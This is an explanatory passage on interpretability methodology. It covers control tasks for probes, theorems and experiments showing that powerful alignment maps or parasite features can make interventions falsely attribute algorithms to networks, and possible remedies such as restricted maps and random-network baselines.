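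In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking probes with *control tasks*. A control task gives every word a fixed random label, so that *jam* might always be 3 and *pen* always 1. No network could have learned these labels from ordinary text, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them during its own training. The measure is the gap between the probe's score on the real property and its score on the random labels. If a probe got 97% on parts of speech and 60% on random labels, that would be fairly good evidence that the network encodes parts of speech. If it got 97% and 95%, the probe might have learned the parts of speech entirely from its own training.

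Researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) showed that the same problem arises with the alignment map used in interventions. Interventions had seemed to avoid the problem because changing a hidden state tests whether the network uses the information in it.

### Any algorithm for any network

The rotations that DAS normally uses are only one kind of alignment map. Sutter and colleagues considered what happens if the map can be any function that is reversible, however complicated. Their theorem rests on five assumptions:

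1. Someone could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, there is some hidden state that makes the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one spare unit in each layer.
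5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Under these assumptions, the network counts as implementing every algorithm for the task, with an IIA of 100%.

The task with two pairs of objects shows how the proof works. Take a network that solves it and keeps all 16 inputs distinct, and suppose for simplicity that its hidden state has two dimensions. We can read each input as a binary number, so that (1, 1, 0, 1) is 13 and (0, 1, 0, 0) is 4. Now let the map turn each input's hidden state into two new coordinates, both equal to the input's number:

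```
base   (1, 1, 0, 1)  →  (13, 13)
source (0, 1, 0, 0)  →  (4, 4)
```

The first coordinate will stand for B1, which records whether the first pair matches. This is allowed because the input's number determines B1. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (4, 13). No ordinary run produces this combination, so the map can convert it back into any hidden state not already assigned to another combination.

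To choose a hidden state for (4, 13), we work out what the algorithm would answer. The first pair of input 4 doesn't match, and neither does the second pair of input 13, so the answer should be True. By the third assumption, some hidden state makes the network answer True, so we map (4, 13) to that state. Once we have done the same for all 240 mixed combinations, every swap gives the predicted answer.

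The map is now a lookup table with 240 rows, and whoever filled it in did the comparing. A different algorithm would only need different rows. Chalmers worried about much the same trick, in which every region of a system keeps a record of everything that has happened. The full proof covers infinitely many inputs and repeats the construction layer by layer. There are always enough free hidden states, because the states that lead to a given answer fill a continuous region and so outnumber the combinations that need a place, which are countable.

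Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second assumption, provided its numbers have unlimited precision. They also checked 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same hidden state. The hand-built network in the third section violates the assumption, since (0, 0) and (1, 1) both set h1 and h2 to 0. The theorem doesn't apply to networks that discard information in this way.

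Restricting the mapping to rotations blocks the construction. Once we have chosen the axes, the positions of the base and the source determine the position of the mixed state, so we can't use a table to assign it freely.

### Learned maps and untrained networks

Gradient descent may not find such a map even though one provably exists, so Sutter and colleagues repeated the DAS experiments on equality, using reversible neural networks as maps. With rotations, IIA fell in the deeper layers, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With the reversible networks, it was close to perfect in all three layers for both the both-relations and the left-relation algorithms. The earlier conclusion that the network had combined the two relations by its second layer therefore depends on the assumption that it encodes them linearly.

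The algorithm that passes on the identity of the first object stayed near 50%, even with the powerful map, seemingly because the map couldn't memorise the enormous table that the proof requires. When Sutter and colleagues cut the map's training set from 1.28 million pairs to 1,000, it could memorise those 1,000, scoring above 99% on them.

A second task gave a clearer test, because Sutter and colleagues trained each network to use a known algorithm. The input has three pairs of objects, and the output is True if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does. The first network's algorithm starts by working out whether the left and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and right pairs both match. The second network's algorithm starts by working out whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair does. When applied to the layer trained to hold these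 intermediate results, linear maps gave the right algorithm a perfect score in both networks, and the wrong one about 0.75 in the first and 0.65 in the second. With nonlinear maps, the wrong algorithm scored as well as the right one, or almost as well.

The powerful maps also worked on untrained networks. In a small network with random weights, the both-relations algorithm reached an IIA above 80%. The test objects were new, so the map can't just have memorised them. An untrained layer scrambles its input but can keep all the information in it, and the map had presumably learned to compare the scrambled objects.

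For a more realistic case, Sutter and colleagues used the Pythia language models, whose checkpoints from throughout training are public. The task was again to name the recipient, in sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The candidate algorithm records in one variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person's name. Of the four model sizes tested, only the two larger ones, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps achieved perfect IIA on untrained models of all four sizes.

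This goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. It is possible because the base and source almost always differ, so a swap creates a state that doesn't occur in ordinary runs. The map can send that state to wherever the network outputs the right name. If the base and source were the same, the swap would change nothing and the untrained model would give its usual useless answer.

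The simpler maps were more informative. In the largest model, the most complex map had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, while the IIA of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the model therefore encodes the variable linearly, but they say they can't justify it formally, and the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. The *non-linear representation dilemma* is that linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes in another way, but there is no principled point at which to stop making the map more powerful.

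One test did separate trained from untrained models. When the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training, the nonlinear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained version it still scored perfectly, and a linear map did reasonably well. This is probably because a trained model processes different names in the same way, so a map fitted on some names works for others. An untrained model doesn't, so the map had to learn separately which states produce each name. The equality task had only two answers to learn, which may be why the map still worked on untrained models there when the objects were new.

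### The dormant pathway

Restricting the map to rotations prevents it from being a lookup table, but it can still produce misleading results. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an *interpretability illusion* that needs only a single direction in a hidden state. A network with three hidden units is enough to show it:

```
h1 = x      h2 = 0      h3 = x
y  = 2 h2 + h3
```

The input x is 0 or 1, and the output always equals x. Only the unit h3 carries the input to the output. The unit h1 also encodes the input, but it does not affect the output. The unit h2 could affect the output, but it is *dormant* because it is always 0.

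Now suppose we describe h1 and h2 by their sum and difference, which rotates the axes by 45°. The base is x = 0 and the source is x = 1. If we take the sum from the source (1) and keep the difference from the base (0), h1 and h2 both become 0.5. The output is then 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1, the same as if we had swapped x itself. The opposite swap also works, so the IIA is 100%, even though the edit never touches h3. The edit takes the source's value from h1 and uses h2 to change the output, but the network itself never connects the two.

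Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an edit can involve directions the output ignores and still be faithful. (Atticus Geiger was an author of both papers.) The tilted network in the third section is an example. Its output depends only on h1 + h2, so it ignores the difference between them. Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 0). Swapping V1 should give True, because both inputs are then 1, and swapping r1 does give True. If we swap only the sum h1 + h2, we get 1.28 − 1.8 = −0.52, or False. The correct edit has to change the difference as well, because the network stores V1 in a direction that lies partly along that difference.

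So a researcher can't dismiss a result just because it uses an ignored direction. The three-unit example was misleading because it joined two things the network keeps separate.

### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed that such false connections can also join unrelated concepts. Their thought experiment starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, so that "the key" takes *is* and "the keys" takes *are*. They add one neuron, which is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one on every input.

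Suppose that the model also has a direction for verb number, where negative values produce *is* and positive values produce *are*. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so let their value be −0.5. We again describe the two numbers by their sum and difference, and swap the sum:

| | Gender neuron | Verb number | Sum | Difference | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: the man | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | is |
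| Source: the woman | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | is |
| Base with the source's sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | are |

The subject's gender now appears to control whether the verb is plural. Swapping only the gender neuron would do nothing, because the rest of the model doesn't use it, and neither would swapping only the verb number, because it is −0.5 in both runs. The effect appears only because the map combines the two. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. It needs a *discriminative direction*, which separates the inputs into two groups, and a *steering direction*, which changes the output. Unlike Makelov's dormant unit, the steering direction can be one that the model uses all the time.

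Real models don't have a neuron that someone added for the purpose, but they often have directions that separate inputs by features irrelevant to the task. *Parasite Features* proves when this is enough. With any invertible linear map, swapping one coordinate has the effect

h_new = h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w

where r is the direction the swap reads from and w is the direction it writes to. A rotation forces r and w to be the same. With other linear maps they can differ, so the swap can read gender and write verb number, as strongly as necessary.

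For this to work, the swap has to change the verb when the two genders differ and leave it alone when they are the same. Suppose the gender values of a man and a woman differ by at least 2, and those of two men or two women by at most 0.1. Suppose also that a shift of 3 along the steering direction always changes the verb, while a shift of less than 0.5 never does. If the two directions are at right angles, the map can multiply the gender difference by any number between 3 / 2 = 1.5 and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The theorem requires only that such a range exists. A similar theorem holds for rotations, but rotations can't amplify the difference, so the two groups must already be much further apart.

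### Gender, verbs and carrying the one

Sutter, Yao and colleagues then looked for parasites in real models. They used a map that rotates the hidden state and then applies a linear transformation to two of its dimensions, which makes it only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In Pythia-1b and Qwen2-1.5b, this map made gender control verb number more strongly than a rotation could. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best swap with the new map made the intended verb form about 17 times more likely relative to the original one, compared with about 8 times for a rotation. In GPT2-medium, a plain rotation did as well as the new map, at about 13 times, so rotations can evidently find parasites in practice too.

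However, a simpler test would reject the gender rule. Under the rule, the unedited model should continue "the woman" with *are*, and it doesn't. The experiment avoided this problem by scoring changes in the odds and expecting no change when both subjects had the same gender. The result shows that a swap can have a convincing effect without a mechanism behind it, but the model as a whole doesn't fit the rule.

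Addition is a more serious case because the model gets the answers right and the algorithm is plausible. In the school method, 27 + 64 carries a 1 because 7 + 4 is more than 9, but 18 + 11 carries nothing. If the model uses this method, replacing the carry in the first sum with the carry from the second should change its answer from 91 to 81. Mueller and colleagues had included this carry variable in their benchmark, and rotations had failed to find it in Llama 3.1-8B. The slightly more flexible map succeeded, which could easily have been mistaken for the discovery of a carry variable.

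Three further tests suggest that it was a parasite.

The first test was to move prompts to points all over the two-dimensional plane found with the map and record how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry sat at different places along one diagonal of the plane, but the answer changed along the perpendicular diagonal. All the original prompts were in a region where the answer didn't change. In the plane for real subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects were already in the regions that produce matching verbs.

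Next, Sutter, Yao and colleagues deleted the plane from the hidden state. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.1% on average. The model apparently doesn't need the plane to add, but it may still use the plane when it's there, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

The last and most telling test used the same kind of map, trained to make the carry change the answer by some number other than 10. If the number is 3, for example, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 88. No sensible method of addition works like this, yet the swaps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number from 1 to 9. The success with 10 is therefore almost no evidence of how the model adds. These results don't rule out a carry variable, which the model could encode nonlinearly or at another position.

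Whether a feature is a parasite can still be a matter of judgement, because the definition requires the two directions to be causally independent in the model, and *Parasite Features* defines causal independence partly informally. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated in English, but carrying and adding 10 are closely related in arithmetic, so for addition the only evidence that the feature is a parasite comes from the tests.

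### Remedies and their costs

Geiger and colleagues argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that questions about which maps to accept are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. A map that only records the right answer for each swap can't be used to predict the results of new swaps. The test with new names shows that this idea can be useful, but its usefulness depends heavily on what is new. Testing on new objects didn't expose the map on the untrained equality network, and testing on new words didn't expose a parasite in Llama 3.1-8B that made a review's topic control its sentiment. Sutter, Yao and colleagues fitted that map to sentences about topics such as films and dinners, then tested it on sentences about others, such as concerts and breakfasts. Changing the topic made the intended sentiment word about 37 times more likely relative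 to the other sentiment word.

That result makes sense because a false connection can be perfectly regular. If a model has one direction that separates food from entertainment and another that controls sentiment, a map that joins them will work for almost any food. Testing whether a map generalises is therefore a good way to detect memorised tables but a poor way to detect false connections. The test can also reject a correct map if the network stops following the algorithm on the new inputs, as the variable-binding transformer did on programs of unusual length.

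The most common precaution is to limit the kind of map allowed. Allowing only rotations would have prevented nearly all the false results from nonlinear maps, and rotations gave the right result on the two networks trained to use known algorithms. But they can miss variables that exist. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the variable is linear, and otherwise some trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Networks with known algorithms could help to set that trade-off, since a kind of map that fits a wrong algorithm as well as the right one on those networks shouldn't be trusted on others. As with other tests on purpose-built networks, the result may not carry over to language models.

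A random-network baseline is easy to run and would have exposed the most extreme cases. If a map reaches 80% on an untrained network, 85% on a trained one is weak evidence that the network learned the computation. The baseline is less useful against parasites, because training is probably what gives a model clean directions for things like gender and sentiment. A parasite could therefore score much higher on the trained model than on the untrained one and still be false.

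A better control for parasites is to fit the same kind of map to an algorithm that the network almost certainly doesn't use, such as one that adds 3 for a carry. This control does for interventions what random labels do for probes. Lu and colleagues used a similar control when they tried a wrong last step in their binary program. A suitable wrong algorithm is hard to choose. If it is much harder for the map to fit than the right one, its failure proves little, and if it is too similar to the right one, the network may partly follow it.

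Researchers can also avoid fitting a map, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did when they copied whole hidden states between prompts. The result then can't come from a lookup table or a parasite in the map, but it is less specific about which part of the state matters.
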